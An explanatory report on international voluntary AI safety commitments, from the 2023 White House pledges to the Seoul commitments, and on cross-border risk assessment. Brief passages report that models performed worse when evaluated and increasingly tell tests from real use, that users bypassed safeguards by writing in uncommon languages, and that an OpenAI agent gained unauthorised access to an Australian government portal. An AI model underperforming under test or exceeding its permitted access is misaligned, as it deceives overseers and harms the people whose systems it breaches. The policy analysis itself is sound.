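# International voluntary commitments by AI developers and cross-border risk assessment

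## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and why would risk assessment need to cross borders?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise, not required by law, to look for severe dangers in its models and limit them. Since 2023, most of the leading companies have signed several. The two best known, neither of which is legally binding, are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies joined at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which nine governments and nine companies signed in November 2026.

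The commitments cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, but definitions of the frontier differ. The signatories in Seoul meant models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). An earlier official definition had referred to "today's most advanced models". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that without the word "today's", the threshold rises as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any system no more than a year behind the best. A company six months behind the leaders could argue that the commitments don't apply to it under the Seoul wording, but they would apply under a one-year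 margin.

A developer is a company that trains such models, unlike the many businesses that only build products on them. Its safety framework is its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes if-then commitments as the main component of these frameworks. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain safeguards in place before going further. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

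### From company policy to treaty

Promises and rules about AI safety differ in how firmly they bind a developer, which depends partly on who can change the terms.

| Form | Who sets the terms | Who can change them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One developer | The developer, at any time | A safety framework |
| Joint pledge | Several developers, often with a government as host | The signatories, any of which can also walk away | The Seoul commitments |
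| Government-backed code of conduct | Public bodies, usually after consulting industry | The same bodies; companies choose whether to sign | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature | The EU AI Act; California's SB 53 |
| Treaty | States | The member states together | None yet for frontier models |

In practice these forms overlap. Companies sign the EU code by choice, but it exists to help them comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory if they sell in Europe. More than two dozen had signed by December 2025. Developers also began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 now imposes transparency requirements on those frameworks. The Seoul signatories jointly pledged that each company would publish its own framework. The text allows a company to change its framework alone, provided that it explains the change publicly.

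Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from self-governance to inspection under a treaty. Rost has to take the example for the treaty model from another field, using the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Rost also calls voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. That is a strong claim now that statutes in Europe, California and South Korea partly overlap with these commitments. But Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to tell in any detail whether those statutes were changing what developers do.

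### Why companies sign and governments accept

Competition is part of the reason voluntary commitments appeal to developers. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. That risk is smaller if all its rivals promise to test as well. But this only works if each company can tell whether the others are keeping their promises, and developers disclose little about what happened in their own tests.

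On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint pledge on internal controls and outside audits. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories wrote that these steps would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and that it might make sense to turn them into law over time.

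That last remark suggests another motive, influence over legislation. The pledges that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 were to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A company that helped write the pledges has a head start in shaping the law that replaces them, and pledges that work may also make legislators less hurried. It is hard for outsiders to know how much this matters to any one company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies in June 2026 that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, SecurityWeek reported. He would be unlikely to say this if he only wanted to hold off regulation, though a company can want a law and still want to help draft it.

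Governments have their own reasons for accepting a promise instead of a rule. A major law takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Many public bodies also lack staff who could write a good technical rule or check whether a company had met it. In 2024, governments also had no agreed rule to adopt. At the Seoul summit, where companies promised to set limits on risk, 27 governments agreed only to begin developing shared limits, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government announcement.

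Some governments prefer pledges. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" and described the White House Accord as morally binding. The document contains no penalties. When Canada signed the Paris Declaration, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* This common objection is stronger where a government treats the pledge as a replacement for law than where the pledge fills the years before a law can take effect.

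### The steps of a risk assessment

Most of these promises centre on a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to build or release. The Seoul signatories laid out its main steps, and a made-up case shows how they fit together. Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at writing software and wants to sell it.

Risk assessment starts with identifying the hazard, through a process specialists call threat modelling. A model that can find flaws in code can help someone exploit them, so the developer's staff ask who might misuse it and how. They might settle on a criminal with little training who wants to lock up a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Then they trace the attack, from finding a way into the network to encrypting the files, and ask at which points the model would make a difference.

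Next the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers could put the model inside an isolated copy of a hospital network and count how many stages of the attack it completes. They could also play the criminal and try to talk the model into helping, which is known as red-teaming. Reassuring results may be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and they note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

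The developer then chooses a type of threshold to compare the results with. One type, a risk threshold, limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Suppose the developer will tolerate a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. If it estimates that chance at 4% without the model and 6% with it, the rise is two points and the model exceeds the limit.

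Other industries use numbers like these. American aviation regulators say failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, nobody can yet estimate the 4% or the 6% with any confidence. A developer with a product to sell also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

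A capability threshold specifies an ability, so it doesn't require the estimate. The developer might decide in advance that any model able to break into the simulated hospital network without expert help needs extra safeguards. Testers can check that much more easily, but the threshold doesn't show how much harm would follow or why it was set at that level. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company should first decide how much risk it would accept, then work out which abilities would exceed that level, and rely mainly on those abilities for day-to-day decisions. They add that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

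If the model crosses the threshold, the developer applies measures to lower the risk, called mitigations. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, filter its inputs and outputs, check the identity of customers who want the strongest features, or release the model to a small group first. It also has to protect the model's parameters from theft, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. No single measure is reliable, so developers combine several.

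The residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The developer judges it by repeating the tests with the safeguards switched on and having its red team try to bypass them. If the estimated chance of a billion-dollar attack falls from 6% to 4.5%, the increase over the 4% baseline is half a percentage point, which is within the limit.

The developer then decides whether to go ahead. The Seoul signatories promised to proceed only if the residual risk stays below the threshold and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy the model at all. The developer may have to revisit the decision if it adds a new feature or someone finds a new way around the filters. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate a developer's acceptance of a risk before release.

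Audits are one proposed remedy. An evaluation of the software-writing model tests whether it can break into the hospital network, while an audit checks whether the developer is telling the truth about the result and acting on it. Auditors would check whether the testers used the same version that went on sale, whether the filters cover every customer, whether anyone left out a bad result, and who approved the release. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm or be stolen before any customer has used it.

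### Why one country's assessment may not suffice

The hospital in the example could be in one country and everything else in another, under a different government. Developers in the United States produced nearly two-thirds of the notable models of 2024, and developers in China about a quarter, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues cite. People use these models almost everywhere. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) concluded that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

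AI developed in one country has already caused harm in another. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. They also reported that Australia's prime minister said the company gave no notification until 10 September.

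Deciding who sets the acceptable level of risk is harder. Setting a threshold means weighing possible harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and the result depends on whose harms and benefits are counted. The Seoul signatories agreed to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, their home governments, meaning those of the countries where the companies are headquartered. Most of the world's population lives under other governments. A home government has good reason to consider the jobs and tax revenue a developer brings, but less reason to consider harm abroad, such as a ransomware attack on a foreign hospital.

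A home government can also be too cautious from other countries' point of view. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. SecurityWeek reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but criticised how the administration had acted on it. With this order, one government decided whether users everywhere else could access the models.

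A government that wants to assess a foreign model has few good options. It can repeat the tests itself if it has the staff and the developer grants access in time. Few countries have the staff, and none can count on access when the company is outside its jurisdiction. It can also take the company's word, or rely on tests done in another country, which helps only if it knows how the testers worked and can compare their results with others. The Paris signatories saw a role here for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government AI safety institutes work together on testing.

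Even a good safety test done in one country can miss failures that appear in another. Users have sometimes bypassed a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data, so a red team that tests only in English may approve a model whose filters fail in Amharic or Khmer. When national rules differ, a developer can also move to wherever they are loosest, or face incompatible requirements that raise costs without improving safety.

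Coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, less room for countries to try different rules, and long negotiations between governments with different priorities. These drawbacks are probably smaller for shared tests than for shared thresholds. Whether a model can break into a particular simulated network is a factual question, so a careful answer from London also holds in Nairobi. But Britain and Kenya may reasonably disagree about how much extra danger to hospitals to tolerate in exchange for a better programming tool, so they could accept the same test results and still set different limits.

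## Where did the international pledges come from?

President Joe Biden's administration announced the first of these pledges on 21 July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Other governments borrowed from that text, and for about a year each new pledge committed developers to somewhat more than the last. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, later summits focused mainly on investment, access and economic development.

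| Date | Pledge | Convener | Who joined | Main promise | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | US government | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models, secure them, report on them | Any limit on risk |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | G7, chaired by Japan | No list of signatories | Eleven actions across a model's life | Monitoring |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on frontier risks | Firm duties for companies |
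| November 2023 | Bletchley testing statement | Britain | 10 countries, the EU, 9 companies | Government-led tests before and after release | Dates, terms of access |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Britain and South Korea | 16 companies | Set risk thresholds and stay below them | Penalties |
| December 2024 | Chinese safety commitments | AI Industry Alliance | 17 companies | Test models, protect data and infrastructure | Conditions for stopping |
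| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | France and India | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Limits on severe risk |
| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | India | Global and Indian AI companies | Publish usage data, test in more languages | Severe risk |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the pledges. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release. The red teams would test whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or break into computers, whether it could copy itself or control physical equipment, and whether it was biased.

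The companies also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, to protect the parameters of unreleased models, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and video, publish reports on what each major model could and couldn't do, and give priority to research on social harms. The eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, is hardly a safety measure.

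None of the eight commitments made safety a condition of release, although the administration's preamble mentioned a duty to make sure products are safe. A company could discover that its model was good at designing pathogens, report this in general terms and release the model anyway without technically breaking any of the eight. The testing commitment covered only public releases, so a company could use an untested model internally. Some commitments involved outside experts, but the companies hadn't specified who would audit them or hold them to account, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The administration called the commitments only a first step and said that laws and enforcement would have to follow.

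The commitments were also narrower than they appear in the list. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, this would cover nearly every major model of the following years, but if the frontier moved with each release, a company whose new models were never the most powerful available would not have to test them.

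That second reading would have made the pledge almost meaningless for the next group to join. On 12 September 2023 the administration added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, few of which could expect to overtake GPT-4. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any generative model more powerful than the signatory's own best. But it is softer on red-teaming, since red teams need to consider the listed dangers only where relevant to the model's capabilities and use. That is sensible for a company like Adobe, which mostly makes design tools, but it lets each company decide what is relevant.

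In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the White House's voluntary commitments, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By then Biden had issued an executive order that built on the commitments. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The administration had wanted an international version from the start. While drafting the commitments, it consulted twenty governments, including those of Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China's, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

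### The Hiroshima code

The G7 leaders started their own process on advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. They announced a voluntary code of conduct for developers on 30 October, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023).

Eight of the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* correspond to the eight White House commitments, and some passages are almost word for word the same. Developers should:

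1. assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life
2. look for flaws and misuse after release
3. report publicly on what their systems can do
4. share information about risks and incidents
5. publish policies for managing risk
6. secure their systems against theft
7. help users recognise AI-generated content
8. give priority to research on safety
9. work on the world's greatest challenges
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards
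11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The fifth, tenth and eleventh G7 commitments have no counterpart among the eight American ones. The second goes further than its American model by asking developers to keep watching for misuse themselves. The American version only offered rewards to outsiders who found problems. The G7 also lengthened the list of dangers, adding nuclear weapons, models that train other models, disinformation, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across an entire city.

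Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. But the G7 didn't define a substantial risk or choose anyone to decide whether a system poses one, and it let each country apply the code's actions in its own way.

It's also unclear who accepted the code. The G7 addressed it to organisations in general, including universities and public bodies, and attached no list of signatories. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says that the company and a group of other leading companies support the code, which would extend commitments like the White House ones beyond the United States. A welcoming statement on a company's website gives outsiders little to hold the company to. The G7 promised to work on monitoring tools, and a reporting framework run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,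 followed in 2025.

### Bletchley Park

Two days after the G7's announcement, Britain opened the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. As part of the preparations, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading developers in September to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and Inflection also published one.

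On the same day, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out a menu of nine practices. Six of them came from the White House commitments. Britain added monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and responsible capability scaling. The last was a form of if-then commitment, and it supplied the condition for release that the American text lacked, because a developer would prepare to pause if the agreed safeguards weren't ready. The developer's thresholds should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The developer should tell the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and again before release.

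The government stressed that it wasn't requiring any of this, and several companies had already begun to work this way. But publishing the idea as an official list of options gave other governments a starting point for negotiations, and seven months later companies promised much of it in Seoul.

The summit's best-known result was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by intention or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China both joined, which probably explains why the rest of the declaration is vague. The countries resolved to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own circumstances, but they set no limits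 on risk and only encouraged companies to be open about their plans. They also backed a review of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and nine companies (counting Google and its DeepMind unit as one) met without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome, which is the earliest outline of cross-border risk assessment among these pledges. Each government would ensure that outside testers examined the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. It would plan to share the results with countries where people would use the model, if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Those countries remained responsible for protecting their own citizens but gained no right to see the results.

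It is harder to establish what the companies agreed to. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that they would support independent testing of their next models. The testing statement is weaker, because in it the participants recognise the importance of working together on tests without giving dates or describing the access testers would receive. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) says Politico reported in late April 2024 that three companies had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. The wording is loose enough that a company could say it was late or still negotiating, and deny that it had broken a promise.

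Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, and one proposal would have required developers to prove some models safe before deploying them. The summit left both ideas to later meetings.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies adopted Britain's idea of making release depend on risk thresholds. Their commitments also include a paragraph on best practices that, in the copy held by AGORA, repeats the eight White House commitments with few changes.

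### The Chinese companies' commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen Seoul signatories, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, it and sixteen other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge sponsored by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the pledge with the Seoul commitments and finds similar and sometimes identical language, which suggests that the Seoul commitments directly inspired it.

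The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) overlap with the Seoul pledges. The companies promise to put a named leader in charge of safety, have red teams test models before each release or update, disclose what models can do and where they fail, and do safety research. Like the Seoul signatories, they also promise to manage risk from development through deployment.

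The main difference is that the Chinese signatories undertake to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which sound like thresholds, but don't promise to stop if a model exceeds one. When testing large models, they also give priority to reasoning and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital would want these results before buying a model, but they don't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Seoul's signatories agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments, while the Chinese text gives outside testers no role.

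In other respects the Chinese pledge goes further. It isn't limited to frontier models. The companies promise to detect attempts to corrupt their training data, encrypt operational data, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure and keep an emergency plan for security incidents. They also promise suitable safeguards when they release open-source models. Seoul's signatories made no specific promise on this point, though it matters a great deal for companies such as DeepSeek that publish their models' parameters.

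Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have found red lines too restrictive because it wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The ministry's backing could still give the pledge more weight than its wording suggests. Recommendations and a joint pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a pledge of this kind may be an early version of rules that will bind Chinese companies.

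A revised version of the Chinese commitments moved closer to Seoul's concerns. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, launched it in July 2025 as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of frontier systems in high-risk situations, but it still had no rule for stopping. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and concluded that safety ranks below economic growth in Chinese policy. The conclusion fits the text, but DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence for it because the association launched the framework in its members' name and published it without a list of companies.

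### From safety to action to impact

The summits' names reflect the change, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

France and India co-chaired the Paris meeting. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which is separate from the Paris Declaration of November 2026. Its priorities were wider access, open markets, jobs and AI's energy use. It still covered safety, but did not include deadlines, new tests or the shared limits on risk that governments had agreed in Seoul to develop.

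The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security.

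Work on severe risk continued in Paris but was peripheral to the summit. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then, and Chinese institutions launched their safety association on the summit's sidelines. Before the summit, Singer hoped more Chinese companies would use the occasion to join the Seoul commitments and publish their own frameworks, as a stopgap while Washington and Beijing failed to agree.

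Representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles in New Delhi, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also announced two commitments by companies. Leading global developers joined, as did Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026).

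The first commitment is to analyse how people use AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings. These should help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The second is to test systems more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and varied cultural settings. The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) says the aim is to make AI work well across languages, cultures and real uses. Neither commitment sets a condition for releasing a model.

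### Why the focus moved, and whether it should have

Part of the explanation is that each host chose the subject. France wanted investment and a European AI industry, and India wanted affordable systems that work for its own population. The American election also mattered, because the Biden administration had written the first pledge and its successor thought much of this agenda held back American companies. In Seoul, companies had already made the promises on severe risk that they were willing to make. The next step would have been to check those promises or make them binding, which is much harder to agree on at a summit.

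Supporters of the change can point out that the early pledges represented very few people. None of the ten countries in the Bletchley testing group was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Participants at Bletchley had already raised the situation of developing countries, which often lack the infrastructure to build AI but will still be affected by it. Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme for AI development, focused on Africa. Non-profit organisations and trade unions had also criticised the guest list in an open letter, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* (2023). In New Delhi, Vaishnaw presented the company commitments as the start of a view of AI governance led by the Global South.

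Another argument, an economic one, is that a farmer loses something now if a model works badly in their language, while nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the New Delhi summit as a decisive turn from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Many participants at Bletchley had also asked governments to tackle present harms, such as bias and false information, as urgently as frontier risks.

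The word "theoretical" was soon outdated, because the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia came only four months after the New Delhi summit. Severe risks also concern poorer countries. A clinic with one part-time technician is less able to survive a ransomware attack than a large hospital in London, so its government could value a foreign testing institute's results as much as cheaper access.

The New Delhi commitments also do little to fill that gap. Aggregated data can show that many accountants use a chatbot, but it would not reveal a one-in-ten-million conversation about a nerve agent. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published large usage studies in 2025, so for them the promise was largely to continue. Multilingual testing is more useful for safety, but mainly if developers test a model's safeguards in each language as well as its answer quality, which the commitment as announced doesn't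 clearly require.

A summit can in principle address both frontier risks and present harms, and the chair at Bletchley recorded general agreement that work on one doesn't exclude work on the other. But ministers have only two days and a short final text. The companies that made commitments at Seoul were due to publish safety frameworks by a later summit, while the New Delhi summit gave them no comparable task. Severe risk became central to a major joint pledge again only in the autumn of 2026, with the White House Accord and the Paris Declaration.

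## What exactly did companies promise in Seoul in 2024?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are about 800 words long. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the Seoul summit, published them on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

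Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). They were Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. DeepSeek, whose low-cost chatbot had just sent Nvidia's share price down, was not among them.

The document's only deadline required each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The original text has no separate date for companies that joined late, so Nvidia and the other three formally had a weekend to publish theirs. Missing the deadline is the easiest breach to prove. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty companies still had no framework.

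### The eight commitments

The companies agreed to three outcomes, which cover risk management (commitments I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). They didn't define a breach or choose anyone to rule on one, so the last column of the table gives the clearest example of a breach for each commitment.

| | What the company must do | When | A plain breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks, including how well its safeguards work | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | Releasing a frontier model without assessing it |
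| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, and monitor how close models come | In the framework, then continually | A framework without thresholds |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | In the framework | No account of safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk to be below it | In the framework, then whenever a model reaches a threshold | Releasing a model that the company itself puts above the threshold |
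| V | Keep improving its ability to do all this | Continually | Abandoning the work |
| VI | Keep to I–V, and assign people and resources to them | Continually | Ignoring its own framework |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out I–VI, and give trusted actors more detail | No date | Publishing nothing, with no grounds for secrecy |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | No date | Silence on the subject |

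Much of what companies promised was to write things down. Under commitments II, III and IV, they set out thresholds, explain safeguards and describe the processes they "intend to follow". Commitment VI matters because it requires companies to do what they wrote, which they could otherwise ignore.

### A model that nears its threshold

Suppose a developer is about to train a large general-purpose model. Under its framework, a model poses an intolerable risk if it lets people with an ordinary biology degree plan the production of a known pathogen. To measure this, the developer gives volunteers with such degrees harmless stand-in tasks and has experts mark the answers. Volunteers with only a search engine pass 10% of the tasks. The developer sets its threshold at a 50% pass rate.

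Commitment I calls for a risk assessment before training where appropriate. The training data in this case include thousands of virology papers, so it would be hard to argue that an assessment was inappropriate. The developer has to consider what the model will be able to do, how people might use and misuse it, and how well the safeguards will work. The developer should also consider the results of any tests run by a government institute or an independent laboratory.

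When training is two-thirds complete, volunteers using the unfinished model pass 44% of the tasks. Commitment II requires the developer to monitor how close the model is to the 50% threshold, explain how it chose that figure, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The developer should also have sought input from trusted actors, and its threshold should be consistent with international agreements that its home government has joined. The obvious one is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but doesn't specify how much help a computer program may give, so it can't be used to choose between a threshold of 50% and one of 30%.

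The developer doesn't have to stop at 44%. Under commitment III, it should already have explained how it would choose safeguards, and it now has a reason to start using them. Besides the usual refusals and filters, it could remove the virology papers from the remaining training data. The signatories also mentioned protecting the parameters of unreleased models, which is urgent here because this model hasn't been trained to refuse yet.

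With the finished model, the volunteers pass 58%. Under commitment IV, the developer must follow its written process. It may develop the model further or deploy it only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold, so it repeats the test with the safeguards on. If the volunteers pass 15% and skilled red-teamers can't get around the filters, it can go ahead. If the red team gets through in an afternoon, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and test again, or perhaps offer the model only to a few vetted laboratories. If no measure keeps the risk below the threshold, the developer has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

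Comparing residual risk with a capability threshold is difficult because filters don't change the model's underlying capabilities, so it still scores 58% without them. The signatories addressed this by allowing companies to define thresholds using capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people will use the model, or a combination of these. The developer could therefore state that its 50% threshold applies to the model as customers receive it. This doesn't help with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove the safeguards, making 58% the relevant score again.

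Commitment V also applies after release. The developer has to keep checking that its safeguards work, so if somebody publishes a way around the filters six months later, the developer must look for further measures. It also has to contribute to best practice and international standards and take them into account, which it could do with very little effort.

The signatories didn't define deployment, so it is unclear whether a model counts as deployed if the developer never sells it but lets its own staff use it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, regretted that the signatories had included nothing about internal use. The developer could argue that it had finished developing the model and hadn't deployed it. Nothing in the document clearly rules out that argument, though it would defeat much of the commitments' purpose.

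### What the wording leaves open

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. It qualifies assessment before and during training, the use of outside test results, the home government's input on thresholds, and the sharing of details with trusted actors. The last three involve outsiders, but the company alone decides what is appropriate. The developer in the example could choose its 50% without consulting anyone and keep the 58% to itself. This would look bad, but critics would struggle to identify a commitment it had broken.

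"Adequately mitigated" has a similar problem. Commitment II treats a severe risk as intolerable unless the company has adequately mitigated it, but the signatories didn't define what counts as adequate. A developer satisfied with filters that stop 95% of dangerous requests and one that insists on 99.9% could both claim to comply.

The company's freedom to choose its thresholds matters more than either phrase. If the developer had picked 60% instead of 50%, its finished model would never have reached the threshold, and the last part of commitment IV would not have applied. Commitment II requires companies to explain their thresholds, but they can give little detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly linked its capability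 thresholds to that definition.

The preamble also lets companies change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" if they publish the change and the reasons. Read narrowly, this allows a company to improve its tests or move a threshold. But the words in brackets seem to count the eight commitments themselves among the approaches, in which case a company could drop even the promise not to deploy if it explained why. This ambiguity now matters in practice, because reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, concluded that four leading signatories had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

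The signatories did agree that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. That has proved difficult even for the companies that wrote the thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's covers meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". The 58% in the example wouldn't show whether the model had crossed any of them. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold.

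### Was the science too young for fixed rules?

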